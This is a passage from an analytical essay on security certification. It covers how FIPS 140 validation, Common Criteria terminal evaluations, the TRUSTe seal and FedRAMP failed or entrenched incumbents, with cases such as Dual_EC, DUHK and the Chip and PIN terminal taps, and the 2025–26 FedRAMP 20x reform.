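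The banking software that IBM supplied for the card was outside the evaluation. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, explain how an attack discovered in 2001 bypassed the hardware. The software was supposed to stop any one person from extracting the most sensitive keys, which were 112 bits long and consisted of two 56-bit halves. The card also supported older 56-bit keys, which an attacker could find by trying every possibility, so the software refused to export a long key under the protection of a short one.

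However, the card did not check that the two halves of a long key belonged together. An insider could have the card generate two short keys, find both by trial and error, and combine them into a long key that the card accepted. The card would then export its other keys encrypted under this one, and the insider could decrypt them all. Finding two 56-bit keys takes at most 2^57 guesses, compared with up to 2^112 for a proper 112-bit key. In 2001 the search for the two short keys took two days.

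The certified hardware worked as designed and protected the keys from physical attack. But the software decided which requests the card would carry out, and a series of permitted requests was enough to reveal the keys. A certificate for one part of a system therefore gives little assurance about the whole unless somebody also checks how the other parts use it. Murdoch and colleagues point out that the 1970 Ware Report warned about mixing certified and uncertified components. The report also proposed certifying each installed system separately, a step FIPS 140 does not include.

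According to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers did not know that the certificate covered only the hardware, and IBM did little to tell them. The rating set IBM's product apart from its rivals, but it gave no assurance about the software that customers were buying with the hardware.

### How a suspect generator won approval

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so a module needs a generator that turns a short random seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers. A validated module may use only generators that NIST has approved. From 2006 to 2015 one of these was Dual_EC, which the NSA had supplied.

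Dual_EC uses two published points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s, its internal state. Each step works roughly as follows:

1. The generator multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the digits of the result.
2. It multiplies P by s and takes its next secret state from the result.

An outsider who sees the output cannot normally work out the next state. But if whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ, they can use d × sQ = sP to turn one output into the next state and predict every number that follows. The output omits 16 bits of the first result, but that leaves only about 32,000 possibilities to try.

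The NSA took Dual_EC through two other standards bodies before it reached NIST, as Kostyuk and Landau (2022) describe. Membership fees kept most universities out of the first, the American National Standards Institute, and only national standards bodies could join the second. The algorithm therefore avoided early scrutiny by academic cryptographers. When NIST considered it, researchers warned that its output was slightly biased and that the points might conceal a back door. The NSA replied that anyone worried about a back door could choose their own points. It also said it needed FIPS validation for its own devices that already used Dual_EC. NIST approved it as one of four generators.

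Only vendors outside the certification scheme could take the precaution that the NSA recommended. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) note in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* that the standard required products seeking FIPS 140-2 certification to use the published points. When OpenSSL's developers asked their laboratory whether they had any choice, it told them they did not. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a NIST presentation in 2013 traced the points "ultimately" to the algorithm's designers at the NSA.

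John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer and co-author of the standard, wrote in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it. The editing committee ignored or played down outside criticism and wanted existing implementations to comply with the standard. The NSA had influenced the standard to suit equipment it already had, as an incumbent vendor might.

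Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly in 2007 that Dual_EC could contain a back door. NIST did not advise people to stop using it until September 2013, after newspapers reported on NSA documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA knows d, but Kelsey accepted that the algorithm should never have entered the standard in that form.

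Certification also influenced which products used Dual_EC. The security company RSA made it the default in its encryption tools, and news reports later said that the NSA had paid RSA to do so. Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, replied in 2014 that the customers for these tools were increasingly the federal government and its suppliers, and that the default helped RSA meet certification requirements. But the other three approved generators would also have met those requirements, and were about a hundred times faster.

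To measure the danger, Checkoway and colleagues replaced the published points with their own, for which they knew d, and attacked encrypted web connections. On a cluster of four servers, the attack on one of RSA's libraries took at most about two and a half seconds. The attack on another RSA library and one version of the attack on Microsoft's software each took up to about an hour.

Choosing different points would not have been a complete defence either. Juniper's ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen network devices, used Dual_EC from 2008 with Juniper's own Q. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) found in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that attackers had broken into the code and substituted another Q, which would let them decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper announced the intrusion in December 2015. It had said in 2013 that a second generator protected the output, but a programming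 error kept that generator from running in the default configuration. The FIPS self-checks on the second generator were in the part of the code that the device skipped.

### Fixed keys in the public documents

The second generator in Juniper's devices, known as X9.31, had a weakness of its own. It uses a secret key K that never changes, and each step combines the current time T with a stored value V:

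I = E(T), R = E(I ⊕ V), next V = E(R ⊕ I)

E means encryption with K, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and R is the output. Anyone who learns K can reverse these steps and needs to guess only the exact time. Kelsey and others pointed this out in 1998, but NIST's description of the generator did not explain how vendors should create K. If a vendor put the same K in every device, a person who took one apart could attack all the others.

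In *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations*, Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018) looked for vendors that had hard-coded their keys. Their attack is known as DUHK, for "Don't Use Hard-coded Keys". They could begin the search without the products because every vendor in the programme must publish a "security policy" explaining how its module handles keys.

In July 2017, 997 of the 2,516 certificates for products that had used X9.31 still listed it, eighteen months after NIST had removed it from the approved list. Of those, 682 certificates from 288 vendors covered random number generation. The vendors fell into the following groups, based on their security policies.

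| What the security policy indicated | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how the vendor created K | 127 |
| An apparently safe method | 149 |
| A fixed key | 12 |

The 12 vendors had 40 affected product lines and included Cisco and Fortinet as well as much smaller companies. Some described the flaw plainly in documents that laboratories and government reviewers had approved. Cisco wrote that the key was "statically stored in the code", and Vocera wrote that it was "hard-coded in the module".

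The 12 vendors are 4 per cent of the 288, but 7.5 per cent of the 161 that gave any information about the key. If the same rate applied to the other 127, nine or ten more would have had the flaw. But some of the 12 may have been safe. BeCrypt said that the only fixed key in its module was for self-tests, and Neopost kept its key in tamper-protected memory. Cisco agreed with the researchers' reading of its document but could no longer find the source code.

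Cohney and colleagues could obtain the software for only one of the products, version 4 of Fortinet's FortiOS, which runs its firewalls. Fortinet's security policy described the key as "generated external to the module", but both copies of the software they examined contained the same key, an example value that NIST had published for testing. Using this key, they could work out a device's internal state in under a second, after an average of about 8 million guesses at the exact time, and then decrypt private network connections.

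An internet scan found more than 25,000 vulnerable devices. The team recovered the generator's state on these devices, but could recover the keys of private network connections on only a handful. The true number of vulnerable devices was probably much higher, because the scan detected only those whose owners had exposed the administration page to the internet, which is not the default.

Ordinary testing would not have caught the flaw, because the output looks random to anyone who does not know the key. But a careful reader of the security policies could have found it, as Cohney and colleagues did. NIST told them that possible reasons the laboratories missed it included their dependence on vendor fees, the skill of their staff and their workload.

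The study also counts slightly in favour of validation. The researchers could search hundreds of products because the programme required vendors to publish how they handled keys, whereas Infineon had kept the library behind ROCA secret. Vendors of uncertified encryption do not have to publish anything comparable, and they may well have made the same mistake without anyone noticing.

Replacing the old X9.31 generator took a long time. NIST announced in 2011 that it would phase out X9.31, but the generator accounted for 47 per cent of the random number generation certificates that NIST issued from 2008 to 2016. Kelsey told the team that one of the first things he did when he joined NIST was to leave older related generators out of the new standard, which also included Dual_EC. He was surprised to learn in 2016 that products still used the older generators.

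### When a fix ends the validation

In December 2013 OpenSSL reported a bug in its validated cryptographic module. Stephen Checkoway and Matthew Green had found that the module's version of Dual_EC stopped with an error whenever a program tried to use it. OpenSSL published a one-line fix in the report but did not add it to the module, because the module would have lost its validation after any change until a laboratory had retested the module and the government had reviewed the results.

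Steve Marquess, who managed the project, complained that this rule applied "even to address severe vulnerabilities". The delay did no harm in this case because the error kept people from using a generator that NIST had already disowned. OpenSSL decided to remove Dual_EC, which also required going through the process. If the flaw had exposed keys, users would have had to choose between a fixed module without a certificate and a certified module that was unsafe.

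The module had also passed NIST's algorithm tests several hundred times with the error in place. The tests missed it because they ran in a special mode that skipped the step containing the error, in which the generator discards its first block of output. Companies that sold OpenSSL's module under their own names had the same error unless they had found and fixed it themselves.

Marquess's account suggests that the burden of validation also led the developers to write worse code. A validation took about a year on average, and years could pass before the next, so dozens of sponsors wanted as many features as possible in each one. One sponsor paid for Dual_EC, which the developers included although they knew it had a dubious reputation. The developers also avoided trying a better design for the self-check that contained the error, because an unusual version of that check had effectively lost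 them an earlier validation.

NIST now charges a reduced fee of $2,500 when a vendor fixes a published vulnerability, but the vendor must also pay a laboratory and wait for the CMVP. NIST (2025) called the validation process "heavily manual" and out of step with the speed of technology.

Rebranding multiplies the cost of correcting a flaw in a module. If 20 companies hold certificates for the same module and each has to submit the correction, NIST's fees alone come to $50,000.

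Sometimes an agency can avoid a flaw without new code. After NIST withdrew its support for Dual_EC, it advised agencies to ask vendors to switch their products to another approved generator, according to Dark Reading. Most of the affected modules already contained one, so the change did not have to wait for a new validation. Switching works only when the flaw is in an optional part of the module. FedRAMP's concession for the September 2026 changeover would also suit an urgent fix, since cloud providers could run the corrected code at once and record the missing certificate as an open vulnerability.

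### What a fair comparison would need

Slow repairs can cancel out the benefit of testing. A product's exposure can be roughly measured as the number of serious flaws that become public each year multiplied by the average number of days the vendor takes to fix them. Suppose an ordinary encryption library has six such flaws a year and its developers fix each in five days, which leaves users exposed for 30 days. Suppose also that validation cuts the number of flaws in a second version from six to three, but each fix takes 60 days to pass through the laboratory and the CMVP. Its users face 180 days of exposure, six times as many. With half as many flaws, the validated version has less exposure only if its fixes take less than twice as long.

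These numbers are invented because no published study seems to compare how quickly vendors patch validated and unvalidated versions of the same product, or how many flaws each version has. NIST's error rates describe modules before they passed. The 4758, Dual_EC and DUHK are known failures, and a list of failures cannot show how often validation succeeds. Cohney and colleagues counted vendors systematically, but only for one flaw and only among validated products.

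Known vulnerabilities in validated modules are difficult to count. The Masaryk University team's tool collects both Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates, but the team's published vulnerability analysis matches only the Common Criteria certificates to CVEs. In a conference talk, *Insights from Automated Large-Scale Analysis of FIPS 140 Certificates*, Janovsky (2024) listed the matching of FIPS modules to CVEs under "What we're failing at". His example was TPM-Fail, the timing attack on an STMicroelectronics security chip. The vulnerability record and a FIPS certificate name the same chip, but the firmware differs, so a program that matches only names would wrongly link the two. Janovsky asked NIST and vendors to give each module an identifier that the vulnerability database also uses.

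Researchers could start with software that has both a validated and an ordinary version. OpenSSL, for example, has had both, written by the same developers and used for similar purposes. For each published flaw, they could record whether it affected both versions and how many days passed before users of each could install a fix. Unlike a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies, this would separate the effect of validation from differences in the vendors' skill.

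## Payment terminals and website seals: when the seller picks the tester

One reason laboratories might have overlooked the fixed keys, NIST suggested, is that they depend on vendors' fees. The vendor also chooses the laboratory, so a laboratory that asks awkward questions may lose the work of testing the vendor's next product to one that doesn't.

In older schemes, such as the Orange Book, the tester usually worked for whoever would suffer if the product failed. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, gives two more examples. Insurers run laboratories where one person might spend two weeks trying to defeat a burglar alarm. For crewed space flight, NASA hires a competitor of the company that built a system to check it, and pays the competitor by the number of bugs it finds. ITSEC, the European scheme, instead made vendors pay for the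 testing, to save public money and create a more competitive market.

### Licences that nobody seems to lose

The governments behind ITSEC and the Common Criteria foresaw that vendors would look for the most lenient laboratory. They licensed laboratories so that they could exclude any that cut corners.

An example with invented figures shows how likely the loss of a licence must be to deter leniency. Suppose a laboratory earns $1 million a year in profit and could earn $200,000 more by being lenient. If losing its licence would cost it five years' profit, or $5 million, leniency pays unless its chance of losing the licence is above 4 per cent a year. If ten laboratories were equally lenient, the authorities would have to revoke about two licences every five years to deter them.

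Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, no matter how many vulnerabilities people later found in products it had evaluated. In 2012 Murdoch and colleagues, from the same Cambridge group, still knew of no case, and added that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. The group suspected that agencies avoided revoking licences partly because they feared undermining confidence in their own schemes and partly because they did not want to drive testing work abroad.

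No revocation under the Common Criteria seems to have come to public notice since then, but this is weak evidence because agencies tend to publish only the laboratories they currently recognise. For example, the *List of CC (Common Criteria)/ITSEC (Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria) testing laboratories* from Germany's security agency, BSI, gives an expiry date for every recognition, and two laboratories have been recognised since 1992. The agency could decline to renew a poor laboratory, which would then disappear from the list. American or French accreditors may also have suspended laboratories without much publicity.

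The lack of revocations could even mean that licensing works, if regular audits correct weak laboratories before anyone has to close them. But private corrections do not help buyers who already own products that those laboratories passed.

Licensing also gave laboratories a reason to please the government agency that oversaw them, the intelligence service GCHQ. Anderson describes a trial of encryption software in Britain's National Health Service, for which GCHQ wanted a product with key escrow, which lets a third party recover users' keys. A Danish supplier's software worked and cost £3,000 but had no escrow, while a British defence contractor's had escrow but cost £100,000 and, according to Anderson, never became usable. A company with a laboratory licence then evaluated the trials and reported the opposite. Anderson did not know whether GCHQ had told the company what to write or its staff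 had guessed what GCHQ wanted. This is one critic's account, but it describes a clear case of entrenchment, in which a tester favoured an established national supplier over a cheaper and better foreign one.

In the tachograph dispute described in the first section, the British laboratory that evaluated the French profile did not know that its own government, which had licensed it, opposed the profile. The laboratory was an army software company that accepted the work even though, according to Anderson, it knew nothing about the smartcards on which the design relied. Eight years after Britain gave way, the electronic devices began to replace paper tachographs, which Anderson considered more secure.

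### Card terminals in British shops

British banks' "Chip and PIN" system relied on shop terminals to protect customers. When a customer typed a PIN, the terminal sent it to the card's chip for checking. The banks had chosen cards that could not encrypt this exchange, which saved them perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts. Anyone who tapped the wire between card and terminal could therefore collect the PIN and enough card data to make a magnetic-strip copy that would work in cash machines abroad and in some British ones.

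The terminals therefore had to resist tampering. A terminal could meet Visa's rules in any of four ways, for instance if fitting a PIN-stealing bug would take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. APACS, the British banks' trade association, used a Common Criteria protection profile that required a terminal to detect any tapping device "with a high probability" or respond in a way that kept the data safe.

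In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson showed that two of the most widely used terminals in Britain met neither standard. They bought the terminals online for less than $20 each. The Ingenico i3300 had a switch that detected opening and a mesh that detected drilling, but its rear compartment for expansion cards was unprotected. Through small holes in the circuit board behind it, the team tapped the data line with a bent paperclip. For the Dione Xtreme, which VeriFone then sold, they drilled a 0.8-millimetre hole and pushed in a needle. Fitting either tap took minutes with practice. They repeated the attack in a London shop for the BBC and captured a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the alarm.

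Both terminals had Visa's approval, and the Ingenico also had APACS's. The researchers asked everyone involved who had done the tests and whether they could see the reports. VeriFone (2008) answered that the laboratory's name and the report were confidential. Visa (2008) replied that it did not believe the paper contained anything new to it about the terminals' security. If so, Visa had left its approval in place despite knowing of the weaknesses. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and said the attack was harder than the researchers described. It would not name the laboratory or the country that had licensed it. Ingenico did not answer.

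APACS itself approved the Ingenico terminal on the basis of the laboratory's secret report, without the government review and published report that a Common Criteria certificate requires. GCHQ had approved the protection profile but had not heard of the evaluations, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researchers show that Chip & PIN machines are vulnerable to attack*. GCHQ objected to the term "certified" but not to "Common Criteria evaluated". Few shopkeepers would know the difference, and Murdoch and colleagues found that some vendors called their evaluated terminals certified.

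The secrecy removed the remaining check on the laboratory, since nobody could ask a regulator to discipline it without knowing which one it was. APACS refused to revoke its approval, and Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson note in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* that neither terminal was to leave service. The weak approvals also hurt customers, because banks cited the certification of their equipment when people disputed withdrawals.

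It is harder to say how much of this happened because vendors paid for the tests. The researchers concede that the laboratories may have had an impossible task. They proposed, but had not yet built, a second attack in which a criminal slips a thin, flexible circuit into the card slot. No cheap terminal seemed able to stop it, so a tester paid by the government might also have struggled to apply the standard. But an honest tester could have reported that problem. An exposed data line beside an open compartment was also a much simpler mistake, which a careful examiner should have caught.

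Britain has since tightened its rules. Under UK Finance's *Scheme Description and Approvals List* (2024), terminals must pass a Common Criteria evaluation through Common.SECC, a consortium that certifies terminals, and be reassessed at least every six years. The public list shows each approval's vendor and date, although UK Finance cautions that approvals are "not a guarantee of security".

### The TRUSTe seal

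Certifiers that sell website seals are in the same position as the laboratories, because they usually earn a fee only when they approve a site. TRUSTe, founded in the 1990s with support from large technology companies, sold a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal, which TRUSTe awarded based mainly on what applicants reported about themselves.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked the seal against data from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed programs from the sites on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman covered more than 500,000 of the most visited sites, as ranked by a large US internet provider, and did the same for a rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of the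 Better Business Bureau network.

| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17 per cent of trustworthy ones. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less.

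Economists call this adverse selection, where the people most eager to buy something are the ones the seller least wants as customers, as when sick people buy life insurance. TRUSTe's seal failed the signalling condition from the first section because it cost dishonest sites little more than it cost honest ones. Dishonest sites probably also gained more from it, since visitors had no other reason to trust them.

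The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. SiteAdvisor's tests did not match TRUSTe's rules, which let a site send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that users cared more about such behaviour than about privacy paperwork. Commercial sites with forms and downloads also have more ways to fail an automated test. When Edelman compared only these sites, the difference shrank but remained statistically significant. Those estimates imply that certified sites were about one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones, rather than more than twice as likely.

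TRUSTe rejected the study. TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. According to Virus Bulletin's *Web trust symbol can't be trusted* (2006), it also said that many of the worst offenders had since left its list. These claims are compatible with Edelman's findings, because a site can correct its privacy policy and still install spyware. TRUSTe rarely enforced its rules after certification. By Edelman's account, it had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to require a change at any member. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly checks more than 1,000 times, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

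The share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members also rose gradually. By SiteAdvisor's later ratings, none of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 per cent of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had to assume that sites had behaved the same way earlier, but the trend fits his explanation for the seal's survival. Respectable early members gave the seal a good name, and less respectable sites could then buy it and benefit from that reputation until users caught on.

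### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence that a different arrangement works comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to have their pollution audited and chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment they ran there with Rohini Pande. It covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. The researchers moved 233 plants to a new system and left the others in the old one.

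The new system assigned auditors to plants at random, so an auditor could not win business by being lenient. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant. Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was about 59 per cent, and many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants in the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a plant from the middle of the ranking to the 42nd percentile. The state's regulator began changing its rules in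 response, to make audits independent.

Security testers face the same temptation, and the AI auditors that US legislators want to license may too, but parts of the remedy would be harder to apply to them. An inspector can check a reading by measuring a chimney's emissions again, whereas two honest laboratories that test the same firewall may find different flaws. Repeat tests would still expose gross failures, such as a terminal that an attacker can defeat with a paperclip.

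Random assignment also needs an authority that sellers cannot avoid. A factory in Surat could not choose another state's regulator, but a vendor can have its product tested in another Common Criteria country. Laboratories also specialise, so a random draw could send a smartcard to one without the expertise to test it. A scheme would have to draw only from competent laboratories, and the US has only nine laboratories for all types of product. The experiment also made several changes at once, so it cannot show whether rechecking alone, which would be the easiest part to adopt, would have had most of the effect.

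### Whether lenient testing helps small firms

Lenient testing does help small firms get certified. A laboratory that asks fewer questions costs less and finishes sooner, which helps a newcomer short of money more than it helps an incumbent. The BBBOnLine seal was stricter, and its certified sites did better than average, although three failures among 287 sites are too few to rule out luck. But applicants had to belong to a local bureau and go through detailed checks, which created a backlog. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman counted, and it later closed the programme to all new applicants.

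A certificate stops helping a small firm if buyers learn that it means little. They then go back to choosing well-known firms, and a small firm with a better product has paid for a certificate that cannot set it apart from a firm with a bad product.

Large vendors are also better able to get lenient evaluations. If an evaluation costs $200,000, a vendor that submits ten products a year brings a laboratory $2 million and can credibly threaten to switch laboratories, while a start-up with one product cannot. None of the Cambridge studies tested this by measuring whether laboratories are more lenient with their biggest customers.

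Failing to withdraw certificates favours incumbents more clearly. Ingenico and VeriFone kept their approvals after the paperclip and needle attacks, while any new rival still had to pay for an evaluation. According to Anderson, insurers' laboratories in some countries, such as Germany, have withdrawn lock certificates as attacks improved, while American ones have been reluctant to, perhaps for fear of lawsuits.

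Customers had been tougher on insecure terminals than the certifiers had. In 2006 Shell removed terminals from its British fuel stations after criminals had tampered with some. The supplier, Trintech, sold its terminal business to VeriFone and left the market. By 2008 Ingenico and VeriFone appeared to control most of that market, and many banks offered merchants only one make, so merchants could no longer punish the maker of a bad terminal by switching.

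The tighter rules did not shut newcomers out for good. UK Finance's 2024 list of terminals approved under Common.SECC has 107 entries from 17 vendors. Ingenico and Verifone (formerly spelled VeriFone) have 44 of them, or 41 per cent, and PAX has 18. The list shows approvals, not sales, so the two leaders may still supply most shops.

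## FedRAMP: approval of cloud services

FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, also lets sellers choose and pay the firms that test them. For most of the programme's history, most providers also had to find a federal agency to sponsor them, much as vendors did under the Orange Book. In 2025 FedRAMP began removing that requirement. This change is the closest thing in security certification to a before-and-after test of whether a redesign lets new firms in.

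The White House budget office (OMB) set up FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies moving to rented software and computing power would not each have to vet the same service. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the programme. OMB required agencies to use approved services.

### The sponsor, the assessor and the central review

According to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), the usual route to approval ran as follows:

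1. The provider found an agency to sponsor it, normally one that wanted to use the service.
2. The provider hired an accredited assessor, which tested the service against a federal list of security controls and wrote a report.
3. The agency reviewed the report and the provider's plan for fixing weaknesses, then authorised the service for its own use.
4. FedRAMP's central office reviewed the documents and listed the service as approved. Other agencies could then rely on the same documents when they issued their own authorisations.

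Agencies could start using the service after the third step, while the central office was still reviewing it.

The other route went through a board of chief information officers from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. It did not require a sponsor, but the board chose which providers to work with, partly by how widely agencies already used their services. Both routes therefore favoured firms that already had government customers.

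### What approval cost

GAO sent questionnaires to 13 providers that had sought approval, three of them small businesses. Eight estimated their costs, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. The estimates do not all cover the same expenses. One provider's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business's $3 million also covered staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure.

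The small firm in the first section's example, which recovered the cost of its certificate in under five months, would need just over three years to recover $1.55 million.

Part of the expense came from building a separate product. Providers told GAO that they had to re-engineer services designed for commercial customers, for instance by changing encryption to meet FIPS 140-3. FedRAMP (2025) conceded that nearly every service it approved in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was a government version, and that these versions were usually worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. A large provider can spread the cost of a second version over many agencies.

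The process was also slow. By late 2024 the central review alone took more than a year, and a new provider could expect the whole process to take two to three years after it found a sponsor. The newcomer in the earlier examples would spend $3.6 million to $5.4 million on salaries in that time.

### Why newcomers struggled to find sponsors

Four of the providers in GAO's study, two of them small businesses, said it was hard to find a sponsor. Agencies told these providers that they wanted to use the service but did not want to pay to sponsor it. Agencies estimated that sponsorship cost them between $12,000 and $706,000 per service, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) put its average at about $380,000.

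Most of the benefit went to agencies other than the sponsor. In April 2023 the 24 large agencies that GAO tracks held 1,478 authorisations for about 300 approved services, or roughly five per service. If five agencies had split the VA's $380,000, each would have paid $76,000. Because the sponsor paid the full cost, every agency had a reason to wait for another to go first.

An agency had more reason to pay if its staff already depended on the product. GAO's example of a provider that might choose the sponsor route was one that already had a relationship with an agency. A newcomer could need a federal customer to get approval but be unable to get that customer without approval. In July 2026 the VA clarified that vendors could win its cloud contracts without an existing certification (Edwards 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). The clarification suggests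 that some vendors or contracting staff had believed otherwise.

Agencies often ignored the rule for services they already used. In 2019, 15 of the 24 agencies told GAO that they did not always use FedRAMP, and 31 of 47 providers said that agencies had used their unapproved services in fiscal 2017. Agencies told GAO in the later study that this was partly because they had been using some services since before FedRAMP existed, so newcomers could not benefit from the same leniency.

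This is good evidence of how the sponsor rule could entrench established suppliers, but it does not measure the size of the effect. GAO questioned only providers that had got far enough to seek approval, so its evidence leaves out firms that gave up because they had no sponsor.

The official figures also do not show the largest providers' market shares. GAO broke down agencies' authorisations by type of service and security level, but not by provider. Outsiders could have estimated the shares of Microsoft, Amazon and Google from the number of agencies reusing each approved service, but FedRAMP stopped publishing those numbers in July 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

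### What FedRAMP 20x changed

Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022, and in July 2024 OMB replaced the programme's original policy with one that called for more approvals and more automation. GSA announced the resulting reform, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025.

Under 20x, a provider applies to FedRAMP without a sponsor. It has to show that it meets Key Security Indicators, which describe security outcomes, instead of writing long descriptions of its controls. For example, if an indicator requires all staff to log in with a method that resists phishing, the provider would have described its login policy under the old process, and an assessor would have checked a sample of accounts once a year. Under 20x, a program can query the provider's login system every day and keep a machine-readable record of any account that fails. The current rules require an application to show the service's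 status from a check the provider made within the previous seven days, according to FedRAMP (2026).

The reform also shortens the delay in improving an approved product. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complained in 2023 that approval of a significant change took four to 12 months. Providers can now notify agencies of most such changes instead of waiting for permission, and FedRAMP has been extending this option to services it approved under the old process.

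Automation does not remove the conflict of interest, because the provider builds the checks and still hires the assessor. A check may confirm that every listed server encrypts its data but miss a server that the provider left off the list. Implementations in the first pilot ranged from "extremely high quality" to "terribly confusing," according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. FedRAMP (2026) found that reviews in the second pilot went faster when the assessor had read the code behind the checks, but that assessors were unsure how deeply they should test.

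### Who has got in through 20x

FedRAMP opened the first pilot to any cloud-native software provider, although it covered only low-risk uses. The pilot received 26 complete applications between 30 May and 18 August 2025, about ten a month. The traditional process had received 69 in the first ten months of that fiscal year, about seven a month. The comparison suggests that the sponsor rule had been keeping some firms from applying, though a new scheme may also attract a burst of applications that had built up over years.

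The second pilot, for moderate-risk uses, was much less open. FedRAMP accepted only firms that had passed the first pilot, AI services that the government had given priority, and certain security and compliance tools. These participants had a head start over other newcomers from November 2025 until the end of August 2026, when applications opened to everyone.

FedRAMP has renamed its approvals "certifications" and replaced its risk levels with classes. The table shows the 20x results that Will (2026) reported on 3 November in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

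| Class | Replaces | 20x certifications | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "FedRAMP Ready", a preliminary status | 7 | None named |
| B | Low | 12, all from pilots | Google's Gemini for Government, Flock Safety |
| C | Moderate | 1 full, 14 from pilots | Perplexity (full), OpenAI's ChatGPT, Filevine |
| D | High | None | Pilot planned |

FedRAMP granted 34 approvals under 20x in the 15 months since the first ones, or about 27 a year, the same as its average over its first 13 years. But these were in addition to traditional approvals, and the pilots restricted entry for most of that time. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process by November, including some from Anthropic and Cisco.

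The fastest full certification so far went to Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. It received its Class C certificate about nine weeks after that class opened to the public. This is hard to compare with the two to three years estimated for the old process, because only that estimate includes preparation time.

Few of the firms that Will names are small. OpenAI, Perplexity and Filevine are newer to government work than Microsoft, so 20x has admitted challengers, though well-funded ones. The first four firms that FedRAMP (2025) approved were Flock Safety, which makes number-plate cameras, InfusionPoints, Meridian and Vanta. Vanta sells compliance software, and makers of such software were the largest group of applicants in the first pilot. These firms may have found it easier than most to automate their evidence, and they would gain customers if 20x spread.

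Class A looks more useful to a small firm. FedRAMP (2026) accepts a SOC 2 Type II report, a common audit of security controls that many software firms already buy for their commercial customers. Once a federal agency starts using the service, the firm has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. It can therefore win its first government customer before it pays for a full assessment. Only seven products had taken this route by November, three months after it opened. FedRAMP's published results do not show how many 20x firms are small or what they paid.

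### What else changed in 2025

The number of approvals rose sharply in the year that 20x began, but mostly for other reasons. US fiscal years start in October.

| Period | Approved services |
|---|---|
| 2011 to April 2023 | 300 |
| 2011 to September 2024 | A little over 350 |
| Fiscal 2024 alone | Fewer than 57 |
| Fiscal 2025, traditional process | 131 |
| Fiscal 2025, 20x pilot | 13 |

The traditional process produced 91 per cent of the approvals in fiscal 2025. FedRAMP started the year with a backlog of nearly 90 services. In December 2024, three months before GSA announced 20x, it moved almost all its staff to clearing that backlog. GSA (2025) counted 114 traditional approvals by July 2025. Only 69 applications had arrived that year, so at least 45 of the approvals came from the backlog.

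The comparison with 2024 also exaggerates the gain, because that was an unusually bad year. FedRAMP had closed the board's approval route before it had a replacement, and the House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that this had left providers uncertain of their status after they had spent money on the process.

*GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reports that GSA credited FedRAMP 20x with cutting approval times from over a year to about five weeks. But 20x had produced only four approvals by then, so the five-week figure must mostly reflect the traditional process. That process became faster partly because reviewers did less. FedRAMP's board let them check that agencies had enough information to judge the risk themselves, rather than try to eliminate all risk.

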